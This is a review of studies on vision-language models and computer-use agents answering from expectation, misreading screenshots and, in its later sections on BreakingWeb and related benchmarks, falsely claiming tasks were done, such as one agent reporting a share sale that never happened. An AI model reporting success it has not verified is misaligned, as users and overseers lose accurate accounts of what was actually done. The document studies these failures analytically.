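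Vo and colleagues had earlier reported that examples of altered animals don't help. Their results support this for o4-mini but not for GPT-4.1. They showed each model one normal four-legged animal and one five-legged animal, with labels such as "This is a 5-legged animal", before asking about the altered animals in VLMBias. In further versions, they added a statement that someone had verified the labels, and then a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs.

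| Prompt | o4-mini correct | o4-mini prior | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.18% | 97.25% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| Two examples | 1.84% | 80.51% | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| Two examples, "verified" | 2.57% | 77.94% | 23.81% | 72.53% |
| Two "verified" examples and a hint | 8.30% | 13.04% | 60.81% | 30.40% |

GPT-4.1's 60.81% may overstate how well it counted. Of the 91 animals in the test, 68 have five legs, and so did the altered animal in the examples. A model told to expect an unusual number could answer "five" every time and score 75% without counting. Two examples without the hint also suggest that answer, but less strongly. Vo and colleagues didn't report how the examples affected answers about ordinary animals, which would have exposed such guessing.

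The hint had a different effect on o4-mini. It nearly stopped the model from giving the usual number, but almost 79% of the model's responses were then some other wrong number.

Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier result to using too few examples, with too little variety in the examples' answers. That may be part of the explanation, since two examples can't cover five possible leg counts. But more examples and better balance aren't enough for every model. When GPT-4.1 and o4-mini received the same kind of examples, only GPT-4.1 improved much. Qwen2.5-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B gained no more than one point on leg counting from 16 balanced examples.

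Wang and colleagues also used different pictures from those in VLMBias. Their altered animals had one to five legs, and the gains were smaller for animals with more legs. The animal test in VLMBias uses mostly five-legged animals, so it would probably show less benefit.

Vo and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes examples less useful, because o4-mini sometimes questioned the labels in its replies. The Princeton results don't support this as a general rule. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did about as well with examples as the version that answers directly, and turning on reasoning improved the smaller Gemma-4 model. Why the examples helped o4-mini so little remains unexplained. Neither team tested its models with the other team's examples, so it is unclear how much depends on the prompt and how much on the model.

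### Second pictures, crops and outlines

Sun and colleagues tested whether models do better when the relevant part of the picture is easier to see. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images in five areas: missing object parts, counts, fashion logos and patterns, everyday objects, and brain scans. For the scans, they took two types of MRI image of the same patient and copied the tumour region from one into the other. The model has to notice that the tumour and the surrounding tissue don't match, which requires no diagnosis.

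Like GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on the altered images (46.6%) than on the originals (70.7%). These are averages, and results varied widely by area. On counting, GPT-5 dropped from 93.2% to 15.1%. On everyday objects, it did better on the altered images (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so not every change in the benchmark creates a conflict with expectation that misleads the model.

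This benchmark states the usual fact in the prompt, which probably makes the test harder. When Wang and colleagues added such a sentence, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on leg counting fell from 33.0% to 28.9%. The effect on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is unknown, because Sun and colleagues report no results with neutral prompts. Some of the answers that match the usual fact may be based on the statement in the prompt rather than the model's own memory.

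In a second set of tests, PriVE-Tools, the researchers added a view of the altered region:

- A bounding box marks the region without enlarging it.
- A crop enlarges the region and cuts away some of its surroundings.
- A zoom panel shows an enlarged view beside the full image.
- An outline or contour traces the edge of the objects to count or of the tumour.

The close-up views contain no words or arrows, but the researchers knew where the change was when they made the views, so the model didn't have to find the region or decide to look closer. When o4-mini could choose whether to use tools in the VLMBias test, it didn't use them on most questions.

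In a separate test, the model had to compare the original and altered images side by side, without being told which was which. The table shows the changes in accuracy and, after the slash, in the prior-following rate. The changes are in points relative to showing the altered image alone, averaged over the five areas.

| Model | Both images | Crop | Zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +7.8 / −8.2 | +4.5 / −4.3 | +4.2 / −4.4 |
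| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 / −1.7 | +10.1 / −9.5 | +11.8 / −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +10.1 / −18.7 | −2.5 / +3.4 | −1.4 / +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +9.5 / −14.7 | −2.2 / +2.9 | −2.8 / +3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +4.4 / −3.3 | −2.4 / −0.8 | +0.5 / −5.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +4.0 / −4.2 | −5.7 / −2.8 | −8.3 / −1.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.0 / +6.9 | −7.2 / +9.2 | −5.2 / +6.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +11.4 / −9.4 | −1.6 / +3.6 | −0.7 / +2.8 |

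Showing the original image alongside the altered one helped seven of the eight models. It raised average accuracy on counting by 12.1 points, though only to 29.1%. When the altered image was missing a part, average accuracy fell by 17.4 points, perhaps because the original biased models toward the complete object. Comparing two images is also a different task, so these gains don't measure how well a model reads a single image.

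Answering from expectation less often didn't always make a model more accurate. On counting, Qwen3-VL-8B's prior-following rate fell by 23.6 points when it saw both images, but its accuracy also fell, by half a point. The model gave other wrong or unclear answers instead.

Crops and zoom panels helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly made the six open models less accurate. With a crop, InternVL3.5-38B gave slightly fewer answers from expectation, but its share of other answers rose by 8.5 points. A different model scored the open models' answers, which could affect comparisons between the two groups. This is less likely to affect the changes within each model, because the same scorer judged its answers with and without the extra view.

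The benefit also depended on the type of change. Averaged over all eight models, crops raised accuracy on everyday objects by 4.4 points, and zoom panels raised it on the brain scans by 5.3 points. On counting, boxes, crops and zoom panels all lowered accuracy, with zoom panels lowering it the least, by 3.1 points. Outlines around the objects to be counted raised accuracy by 0.7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but lowered it by 6.5 points for the open models.

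The poor results on counting may not conflict with VLMBias, where removing familiar surroundings raised accuracy. Removing them made many subjects harder to recognise, whereas a close-up can leave a bird just as recognisable as before. The prompts in PriVE-Tools also state the usual number, so a model can give that number without recognising the bird.

### Recall that can be redirected and sight that is too weak

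When examples correct a model's answer, the model could probably already see what it needed, since 16 pictures are unlikely to teach it to perceive legs. By this measure, Gemma-4 31B's errors on altered animals came mostly from recall. Examples raised its accuracy from 21.3% to 70.1%, a gain equal to about 62% of the leg counts it had previously got wrong. The same calculation gives 33% for Qwen3-VL 32B. On traffic signs, Gemma-4 reached 99.9% with examples, so they could correct almost all its earlier errors there.

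When examples fail, the cause is harder to identify. Examples raised InternVL3.5 38B's accuracy on counting circles from 63.8% to 89.1% but left it at about 30% on counting animal legs. The circle result shows that the model can learn from examples and count small numbers of plain objects. Either it couldn't make out the legs, or the examples were too weak to overcome its expectation.

A close-up both enlarges detail and directs the model to the right place, so a gain from one does not necessarily mean the model sees poorly. Bounding boxes help separate these effects because they mark the place without enlarging it. They raised the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 5.5 points on average, compared with 7.3 for crops and 8.0 for zoom panels. Most of the gain from close-ups may therefore come from showing these models where to look, and a smaller part from extra detail.

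Weak sight is clearest when a model stops giving the expected answer but still doesn't give the right one. With the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number of legs only 13% of the time and the right number 8% of the time. Similarly, plain shapes have no usual number to recall, yet examples still didn't make counts from 8 to 16 reliable. Models with this fault need to get better at counting, for example through training to point at each object, which helped the small models in VLMBias.

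## Agents that misread the current screenshot

An agent that gets the interface state wrong may have answered from expectation, or it may have misread a small or crowded part of the screen. Researchers can use altered pictures to tell these faults apart because they know the usual answer in advance. In most studies of agents, researchers instead collect failed runs and sort them by what went wrong, so only the details of a case can indicate whether the agent's reading matched something it had reason to expect.

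### Errors about the screen and errors about its parts

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes three open models made on recorded phone tasks, in which the model had to choose the next action at each step. The models were Qwen2.5-VL, a general VLM, and UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, which have extra training in operating software.

The researchers count a mistake only if the agent had enough information to avoid it. In their definition, an action a is "hallucinated" if

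π(a | s) > π(a* | s) and Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

Here s is the information available to the agent, π is the probability that the agent assigns to an action, and a* is the best action given s. Q is the expected success if the run continues as well as possible after the action, and δ is a tolerance. The condition is met only when the agent prefers an action that is clearly worse than another available one. Nobody can calculate Q for a real phone app, so human experts judge the action instead, seeing only what the agent sees.

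Agents make eight types of error. Four are perception errors, in which the agent is wrong about the state of the whole screen, whether an element such as a button exists, an element's attributes, or the relations between elements. The other four are reasoning errors, in which the agent ignores an instruction for the current step, contradicts the history or its own reasoning, uses faulty logic, or lacks outside knowledge.

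Errors about the whole screen and errors about one element can be hard to tell apart, so the annotators ask whether the agent would operate the element to change the screen's state. A loading spinner shows that a page isn't ready, but tapping it does nothing, so overlooking it counts as an error about the whole screen. A play button both shows and controls whether music is playing, so misreading it counts as an error about an attribute of that element. Annotators can record up to three error types for one response.

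These recordings will rarely expose an agent that assumes its last action worked, such as one that mistakes a failed save for a successful one. The history contains the correct actions from the recording, so the assumption is nearly always right. As with a picture of a normal puma, the answer the model expects matches what the image shows.

### A PIN, an inactive field and a missing Back button

In one case, an agent must enter a PIN on an on-screen keypad. The screenshot shows that three digits have already been entered, so the next key should be 7, the fourth digit. The agent infers that it still needs to enter the third digit, 3. Jin and colleagues label this both an error about the whole screen and a contradiction of the history, because the screenshot or the history alone would have given the right answer.

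An agent that ignored the screen and trusted its last key press would have pressed 7, so this error is the opposite of reporting "saved" after a failed click on Save. The agent may have miscounted the digits by one or lost its place in the history, and the case gives no evidence of a specific expectation. A test could show the same agent one, two or three entered digits while keeping the history the same. If it chose 3 every time, the screenshot wouldn't be affecting its answer.

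In another case, the agent types into a text field that it hasn't activated. Many apps activate the search field as soon as a search page opens, so the agent may have expected the field to be ready. But an inactive field can look almost the same as an active one, so the error could also come from misreading whether the field shows a cursor.

Expectation is a better explanation when an agent acts on a page that is still loading. Most screens in use are fully loaded, and the spinner in the example is in the middle of the screen, where it is hard to miss.

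In the example that best fits this pattern, Qwen2.5-VL had to return to the previous screen. It described a back arrow in the bottom-left corner and tried to tap it, but there was no arrow there. Jin and colleagues attribute an error of this kind to "semantic priors". Many Android phones have a Back button in that corner, so the answer matches an expectation about both the object and its position. The model could have used a system command for going back, which was in its list of actions.

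Other cases look more like ordinary errors of recognition or aim. In a test that asks for tiles with cars, one agent picks a tile without one. GUI-Owl intends to tap "Continue listening" but gives coordinates in an area that doesn't respond. Expectation can also mislead an agent that reads the screen correctly. UI-TARS is told to click on the first slide but tries to open the settings panel instead. The researchers suggest that specialised agents follow their own idea of how a task should proceed, even when the prompt specifies the next step.

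### Error rates before and after training

To estimate how common these errors are, Jin and colleagues used other models as judges. They first tested the judges on responses the researchers had labelled. Gemini 3 Flash chose one of the accepted types 81.4% of the time, Seed-1.8 68.8% and Qwen3-VL 60.0%. When several judges disagreed with a label, the researchers reviewed it and sometimes accepted the judges' answer. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also somewhat inflates the judges' scores.

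Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, flagged errors in 57.54% of Qwen2.5-VL's responses, 54.46% of GUI-Owl's and 41.27% of UI-TARS's. The questions were selected because agents tend to get them wrong, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The rates also depend on the judge, as Seed-1.8 flagged errors in only 39.02% of GUI-Owl's responses.

Qwen2.5-VL most often made errors about relations between elements, while UI-TARS most often ignored instructions. Errors of logic and outside knowledge were rare. The judges are instructed to check perception before reasoning and to report only the first error they find, so a mistake like the one with the PIN, which involves both the screen and the history, would probably count as perceptual.

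The researchers then trained the agents to work in a fixed order: describe the screen, relate it to the task and history, choose an action, and check that the action matches the reasoning. They first fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct actions, on 6,000 more. The table gives the share of responses that Gemini 3 Flash judged to contain an error.

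| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.54% | 54.46% | 41.27% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.17% | 34.01% | 35.80% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 35.81% | 30.90% | 29.98% |
| Fine-tuning with the fixed order | 29.33% | 26.91% | 29.13% |
| Both stages with the fixed order | 24.98% | 21.28% | 21.73% |

With both stages of training, the fixed order lowered the error rate by 8 to 11 points, but training without it produced 58–71% of the total reduction. Much of the gain may come from practice, since most training examples came from the two collections of phone tasks that the researchers also used to study errors.

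It is also unclear whether the trained agents rely less on expectation. Describing the screen first could help an agent notice details it would otherwise miss. But a model can also write the description from expectation, as Asadi and colleagues found when models described images that nobody had attached. Testing this would require screens whose actual state differs from the usual one.

### When a failed action counts as a planning error

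In live software, an action can fail, so an agent that expects success can be wrong. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 50 browser tasks from WebForge. They also used AgentNetBench, which compares single actions with recorded ones. A language model then sorted the failures into four types:

- Planning failures, which the paper calls "cognitive", include pursuing the wrong goal, choosing the wrong step and stopping too early.
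- Screen misreadings include taking a closed menu to be open or the wrong object to be selected.
- Hidden-operation failures occur when the agent doesn't find a command in a menu, shortcut or dialog.
- Missed clicks occur when the agent chooses the right control but gives the wrong coordinates.

The paper names missed clicks as the dominant failure on WebForge (70.0%), screen misreadings on AgentNetBench (45.1%) and hidden operations on OSWorld (67.1%). On OSWorld, however, planning failures (82.6%) and screen misreadings (73.1%) were both more common than hidden operations. A task can have several labels, and the four OSWorld rates add up to about 250%, an average of two and a half labels per task.

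The rates aren't comparable across benchmarks, because AgentNetBench scores one action at a time while an OSWorld task can run for 50 steps. If an agent had a 5% chance of misreading the screen at each step, the chance of at least one misreading in 26 steps would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. A rate of 73.1% per task could therefore reflect a fairly low rate per step.

Choi and colleagues classify "assuming a failed action succeeded" as a planning failure, but wrongly inferring that a form or filter has changed as a screen misreading. Both descriptions fit an agent that clicks Save on an address form, gets an error message and reports that the address is up to date.

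Whether a mistake is labeled a misreading may depend on how much the agent writes. The judge's instructions allow it to record a misreading only if there is evidence that the agent misjudged what was visible. An agent provides that evidence if it writes "the confirmation message has appeared" when no message is visible. If the agent moves on without mentioning the screen, the judge is more likely to count the same mistake as a planning failure.

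Different faults can lead an agent to treat a failed action as a success. The agent may ignore the new screenshot and assume that clicking Save had its usual effect. It may check the screenshot for a result but fail to read the error message. Or it may read the message correctly but still conclude that the task is finished. Sharper vision would help only when the agent can't read the message, while an agent that ignores the screenshot needs some way to make the screenshot affect its answer.

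So neither the planning rate nor the misreading rate estimates how often expectation caused a failure. The same problem would arise with the altered animals. A judge sorting errors by stage would probably classify the answer "four legs" as a misreading, even though the probe Vo and colleagues trained could detect the fifth leg in the encoder's output.

In one OSWorld case, an agent wrongly assumes that its action succeeded. It has to play an online video in VLC media player, but it opens the right dialog, misses the Play button and concludes that the task is complete. The missed click is an ordinary aiming error, but the conclusion matches what normally happens after someone clicks Play. A single run can therefore combine poor aim, which makes the action fail, with expectation, which keeps the agent from noticing the failure.

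### What past screenshots changed

Choi and colleagues also gave the agent screenshots from earlier successful tasks as a visual memory. The OSWorld results were as follows.

| Memory | Average score | Planning failures | Screen misreadings | Hidden operations | Missed clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
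| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Complete method | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots slightly reduced planning failures and misreadings, but the agent misclicked more often and failed to find hidden commands more often. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant detail in the extra images. When the screenshots were cropped to the area that an action had changed, the agent failed to find hidden commands less often than it did with no memory.

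The complete method more than halved misreadings compared with cropping alone, but it raised the average score by only 1.4 points. So most of the misreadings it eliminated can't have been the only reason their tasks failed, unless the judge's labels are unreliable. The paper doesn't compare them with human labels.

The paper attributes the fall in misreadings to retrieving only examples that match the current part of the task. But the method also includes a detector that examines recent screenshots and blocks the next action if the agent seems to be in a faulty state. The results don't separate the detector's effect from the effect of retrieval.

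Memory can also create a new expectation. The judge's instructions describe an agent working in LibreOffice, an office suite, that keeps trying to open the code editor Visual Studio Code because a retrieved example did so. The misleading expectation comes from the prompt instead of the model's training, much as it does when some benchmarks state the usual fact before a question.

### Agents that overlook their own success

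Some agents make the opposite mistake and repeat a step that has already worked. In *ProBench*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on more than 200 tasks in 34 phone apps. Models trained specifically to operate software often tapped a search box again after it had become active. The screenshots before and after the first tap look very similar, and the researchers conclude that the models couldn't tell whether the tap had worked. They also fault the models for neglecting the record of earlier actions, which includes the tap.

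The agent may have tapped the search box again because tapping is the next step on most screens with an empty search box, a pattern a model could learn from training on separate screenshots. An expectation of success can't explain the second tap, since an agent that assumed its first tap had worked would have started typing. But the HalluClear agent that typed into an inactive field made the reverse mistake about the same kind of cue. Errors in both directions suggest that the cue is hard to read. Enlarging only the cursor would test this.

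In a second case, Qwen2.5-VL-72B has to find apartments in New York City and filter for three bedrooms. It applies the filter correctly, then keeps clicking the filter button instead of finishing. Yang and colleagues again blame poor use of the history. The agent didn't report the result that applying a filter usually produces, so this isn't an example of an agent assuming success either.

Agents often repeated themselves in ProBench, which stopped a run when the agent gave the same action five times in a row. Its combined figures for unfinished and stopped runs show that the share of failures ending in such loops ranged from 15% for GUI-R1-3B to 62% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But not all of these agents had overlooked a success. Claude 4 Sonnet tried to click the search box on Airbnb's home page and missed it. An agent that tries again after a miss has read the screen correctly but aimed badly.

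The models also differed in how often they declared a task complete. GUI-R1-3B did so in 74% of its failures, compared with 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. UI-R1-E-3B never declared a task complete, even when it had done the task correctly, which the researchers attribute to a lack of examples of the completion command in its training. Whether a model reports success can therefore depend more on its training than on its reading of the screen.

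*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,756 tasks, describes an agent working in EspoCRM, a business program for managing customer records. After the agent's fifth action, the page contained the information it needed to finish, but it misread the page and carried on. At the end, it overlooked the key information again and gave a wrong answer.

The researchers say the agent understood the task, and they attribute the failure to inaccurate perception of the page. The agent may have been following a plan with more steps than the task needed, but the case includes no usual answer that would explain the wrong one, so an ordinary misreading is the simpler explanation.

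Results from the whole benchmark also point to difficulty in reading screenshots. The researchers' best agent completed 15.6% of tasks with screenshots alone, 35.2% with a text description of the page's elements and 53.7% with both. Some of the gain from text may come from easier clicking, because the text gives each element an identifier the agent can use to select it. Adding screenshots to the text didn't help every model. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the base model for their agent, fell from 27.2% with text alone to 22.3% with both.

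### Clicks where a control usually is

Software follows conventions, such as a gear icon for settings, so an agent can often guess what a control looks like and where it is. This usually helps. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Jung et al., 2025) notes that the instruction "Save the document" may lead a model straight to a floppy-disk icon. If another model rewrites this as "Click the button labelled 'Save'", the first model may search for the word and fail to find it.

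Knowing which icons are common can lead an agent to click the wrong one. Kwak and colleagues describe a model that has often seen three dots used for a settings menu and confidently chooses them even when the instruction and the app clearly call for a gear. This would closely parallel answering "four" for a five-legged puma, because the model chooses the usual symbol over the correct one. They use this example to illustrate a type of failure and don't measure how often it happens.

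None of these studies isolates layout expectation. To do so, researchers could move the Save button from the bottom right of a page to the top left, keep everything else the same, and count the clicks that still land at the bottom right. Swapping the icons or labels of two buttons would test expectations about appearance. Without such tests, researchers can't tell whether a click on an empty area was aimed at a remembered position or missed a nearby control.

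Instructions that can't be carried out come closer to such a test, and the OSWorld-G benchmark includes 54 of them. Kwak and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 38.9% as impossible, while UI-TARS and similar models recognised between 0% and 18.5%. Asking Gemini to reason about the screen before deciding raised its rate to 68.5%, and it wrongly refused only 3.3% of the possible instructions. Like the invented Back button, these results show that an agent may try to act when there is nothing suitable to click. But a model trained to always output coordinates would do the same even if it had no expectation about the layout, and we can't tell from these rates where the models clicked.

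Another clue is whether a model repeats the same error. In *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2025) had models locate the same control 64 times and used the area where the most predictions overlapped. This vote should correct many wrong predictions if they are scattered at random around the screen. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a test of locating controls, from 80.11% to 83.57%, removing only about a sixth of its errors.

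Most of the errors therefore remained after the vote, which shows that many wrong clicks are consistent. A fixed expectation could explain this, but so could a model misreading the same unclear icon every time. The sampling settings also limited how much the predictions could vary.

On crowded screens, small targets are probably a larger problem than layout expectations. UI-TARS-72B located 37.12% of the controls in ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses very high-resolution screenshots of professional software. When Kwak and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro first narrow the image to the relevant area, accuracy rose by 28.47 points. The same step added only 2.17 points on OSWorld-G, which has lower-resolution screens. The much larger gain on the denser screens suggests that most of the corrected errors came from difficulty finding small controls. Cropping could also weaken layout expectations by removing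 cues about a control's usual position, but that effect should appear on both benchmarks.

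## Web tasks in which an action no longer has its usual effect

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on familiar web tasks after changing how the websites behave. For example, a page might display "Saved" when the server has stored nothing. This is similar to changing a picture but asking the same question about it.

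### Seven websites and 519 altered tasks

The benchmark, BreakingWeb, uses imitations of seven websites: Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking, the share-trading site Robinhood, a patient portal and a course site. Each of its 519 tasks has a normal and an altered version, with the same instruction and the same definition of success. The researchers altered the sites at four points:

- The content, for example by adding near-copies of the right product.
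- The server's data, for example by scrambling timestamps.
- The network traffic, for example by returning errors, delays or false reports of success.
- The page in the browser, for example by making a button ignore clicks.

Every alteration had to be detectable, and a competent user had to be able to work around it with a few extra actions.

The alteration most like the failed address change is "fabricated success". When the agent adds an item to its cart, the benchmark's software intercepts the request and returns the reply that a working server would send. In one version, the page also shows a green "Saved" message. After a set number of interceptions, requests go through, so an agent can recover if it opens the cart, sees that the item is missing and adds it again.

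A program scores each run by comparing the server's data before and after:

score = weighted share of required changes made − penalties for changing protected data

The score can't go below 0 or above 1, and an agent passes only with a score of 1 and no penalty. If the task is to mark five emails as read, an agent that marks only four scores 0.8 and fails, and one that marks all five plus an unrelated email also fails. The agent's statement about the result doesn't affect the score.

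### One run from the first order to the closing statement

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell all shares of its worst-performing holding and spend the proceeds on the best-performing one. The site returned an error at step 4. The agent noticed the error, switched to the advanced trading form and tried a different type of order there. From step 11, the site returned forged replies that gave the order's status as "pending", and the page showed this status.

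At step 22, the agent ended the run and told the user it had "Successfully sold all 92 shares of VTI", a stock-market fund. It also said it had submitted an order for 79 McDonald's shares. Neither the sale nor the purchase had gone through, and the run failed all eight checks.

A sale order usually ends as "sold", but the page supported only "pending". The agent's claim about the sale therefore resembles an answer from expectation, although the agent may also have misunderstood the status. According to the case description, the site forged its replies to all later attempts, so it isn't clear how the agent could have completed the sale. But it could have reported that the order was pending.

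A shorter run shows a different fault. The same model submitted a return on the shopping site, received a forged success reply and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. The agent didn't look for further evidence, but the run doesn't show that it ignored the page, because the site's reply supported its conclusion, just as a picture of a normal puma supports the answer "four".

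### The drop in success

Six of the agents receive each page as text, and three receive only screenshots. The table gives the share of tasks they passed.

| Agent | Input | Normal sites | Altered sites | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Text | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Text | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | Text | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |
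| Sonnet 4.6 | Text | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Text | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | Screenshots | 33.7% | 15.8% | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screenshots | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Screenshots | 10.2% | 5.6% | 4.6 |

The text-based agents lost 22.9 points on average. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's pass rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on their first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task immediately. The alterations therefore make the tasks harder for people too, but much less so than for the agents.

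Yin and colleagues also report that the text-based agents failed, on average, 49.4% of the tasks they had passed on the normal sites. Some of these failures are probably due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 41.7% of the tasks it had passed, or about 30% of all tasks, but its pass rate fell by only 27.6 points, so it must have passed about 2.5% of all tasks only in their altered version. Those new passes were probably due to chance, which would also make the model fail some tasks it had passed before.

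Fabricated success accounts for 504 of the text-based agents' 3,114 altered runs, and 70% of those runs failed, barely more than the 67% for all altered runs. But the tasks differ in difficulty, so the drop from the normal version is a better measure. That drop was 51.5 points for tasks altered only by a silent failure and 4.8 points for tasks altered only by near-copies of the right item. The researchers warn that they didn't assign tasks to these groups at random, but a gap this large suggests that silent failures cause much of the overall drop.

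A smaller experiment varied the number of intercepted requests from zero to three. The pass rate fell with each increase for all three agents tested. If the agents had never checked their work, one lost request would have done about as much harm as three. The continued fall suggests that they sometimes noticed a lost request and tried again, but didn't always keep trying.

### What the failure labels measure

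The nine agents failed 3,469 altered runs. A program sorted 3,037 of them using fixed rules, which it applied in the order shown in this table. The counts for screenshot-only agents are the published totals minus the text-based counts.

| Label | Rule, in short | Text-based | Screenshot-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading success | Agent declares the run finished, a required change is missing, and its last reasoning contains a success word | 1,134 | 320 |
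| Premature finish | Same, without a success word | 246 | 187 |
| Repeated action | At least five identical actions in a row | 123 | 667 |
| Early stop | At most five steps and no declaration | 8 | 16 |
| Overreach | All required changes made, but protected data changed too | 330 | 6 |

In the 1,454 runs in the first row, the agent seems to claim success although a required check failed. The search for these runs looks for success words, including "saved", "submitted", "confirmed", "added", "done" and "sent". The researchers point out that this search is sensitive to wording, so "I have submitted the form" puts a run in the first row, while "I have finished this task" puts it in the second.

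More seriously, the search could put an agent that recognised its failure in the first row, because "The address was not saved" contains "saved". The program also searches the agent's last reasoning, which may differ from what it told the user. The researchers therefore rely on the first two rows combined, which they call "belief failures". These match the earlier definition of false completions and account for 1,887, or 62%, of the classified failures.

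The program also doesn't check what the page displayed before it applies the label "misleading success", so the label doesn't necessarily mean that the page misled the agent. The text-based agents have 1,134 failures with this label, but the fabricated-success tasks produced only 354 failures of any kind. At least 780 of the labelled failures therefore come from tasks with a different main alteration, although some of those tasks also include a forged reply.

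In one such task, Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value product in a price range. It bought a near-copy of the right product and announced that it had placed the order. This counts as a false completion because the required order is missing, but the agent's mistake was choosing the wrong product, not assuming that a failed action had worked.

The program left 432 failed runs unclassified. Most ended without the agent declaring the task finished, and they can include runs in which the agent correctly reported that it couldn't complete the task. Of the 432, 250 came from text-based agents, all of them Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6. These were by far the slowest text-based models, so time limits may have ended many of the runs. Including the unclassified runs lowers false completions from 75% to 66% of failures for text-based agents, and from 42% to 37% for screenshot-only agents.

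The classification covers only altered runs, so it doesn't show how common false completion is on the normal sites. False completion also happens without a planted fault. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a study of agents that work in parallel, the system reported success in 111 of its 125 failed tasks.

### False completion without screenshots

Text-based agents select elements from a list instead of an image, so they can't overlook a faint icon or click a few pixels off target. Poor vision therefore can't have caused their false completions, which made up three quarters of their classified failures.

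The screenshot-only agents more often failed without declaring the task finished. They ended only 38–51% of their altered runs by declaring the task finished, while four of the six text-based agents did so in 99–100% of theirs. Actions that made no progress, mostly the same action repeated, accounted for 57% of the screenshot-only agents' classified failures, compared with 7% for the text-based agents.

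The screenshot-only agents have many more failures of other kinds, which lowers the share that are false completions and makes false completion look much rarer among these agents. For the three models that ran in both forms, the published figures also give false completions as a share of all altered runs.

| Model | False completions, text | False completions, screenshots | "Finished" runs that had failed, text | "Finished" runs that had failed, screenshots |
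|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 24% | 54% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 46% | 65% | 94% |
| Opus 4.7 | 29% | 28% | 55% | 65% |

False completion does not seem to be purely a visual problem. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 made this error about as often when they read the page as text as when they saw screenshots, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made it more often with text. Vision could still contribute, since each model's claims to have finished a task were wrong more often with screenshots.

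The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two groups differ in more than their view of the page:

- The text-based agents also receive their last action, any error message it caused and the page's address. The screenshot-only agents receive none of these from the software.
- The screenshot-only agents have to give coordinates for every click. Their pass rates on the normal sites were 21–51 points lower, so many runs probably stalled before the agent had any reason to declare success.
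- Both prompts tell the agent to verify the task before finishing. The screenshot-only prompt also requires it to write down, at every step, what its last action did and whether it has met the goal.

The rule for repeated actions may also affect the groups differently. Five scrolls in a row would probably count as a repeated action, even if the agent was just reading a long page. A fairer test would use the same software, actions and prompt for both groups and change only the form in which the agent receives the page.

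### Failed clicks without a false confirmation

In many BreakingWeb tasks, the site shows that an action has worked when it has failed. Other benchmarks from 2026 make actions fail without this false confirmation, so the agent's main clue is that the screen hasn't changed as expected. The most informative of these is *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten websites. The models received screenshots, the page's code and a history of their actions. A program checked whether they reached certain points in each task.

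| Condition | Checks passed, average of the models |
|---|---|
| Normal sites | 54.3% |
| Clicks and typing fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46.1% |
| Some controls need a double-click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
| Some controls need a double-click, with no explanation | 26.2% |

People passed every check in all four conditions and needed seven actions per task on the normal sites. If each action works 65% of the time, an agent that needs seven actions and never retries a failed one would complete all seven only about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). The models still passed about 85% as many checks as on the normal sites. The comparison is rough because the checks count partial progress, but the models must have noticed many of the failures and tried again.

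In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) saw the same habit in eight phone agents. When an action was lost or delayed, the agents usually repeated it, and for most of them such faults did less harm than layout changes or unexpected pop-ups. But in some runs, the agent carried on as if the lost action had worked and declared the task complete, even though the screen had never changed.

The double-click condition is closer to the five-legged puma because the controls look normal, but a single click selects an item instead of opening it. Explaining the rule on the page raised the average by only 5 points. In the two double-click conditions, 96% to 97% of runs repeated an action consecutively, compared with 58% on the normal sites. One agent repeated the same action 92 times.

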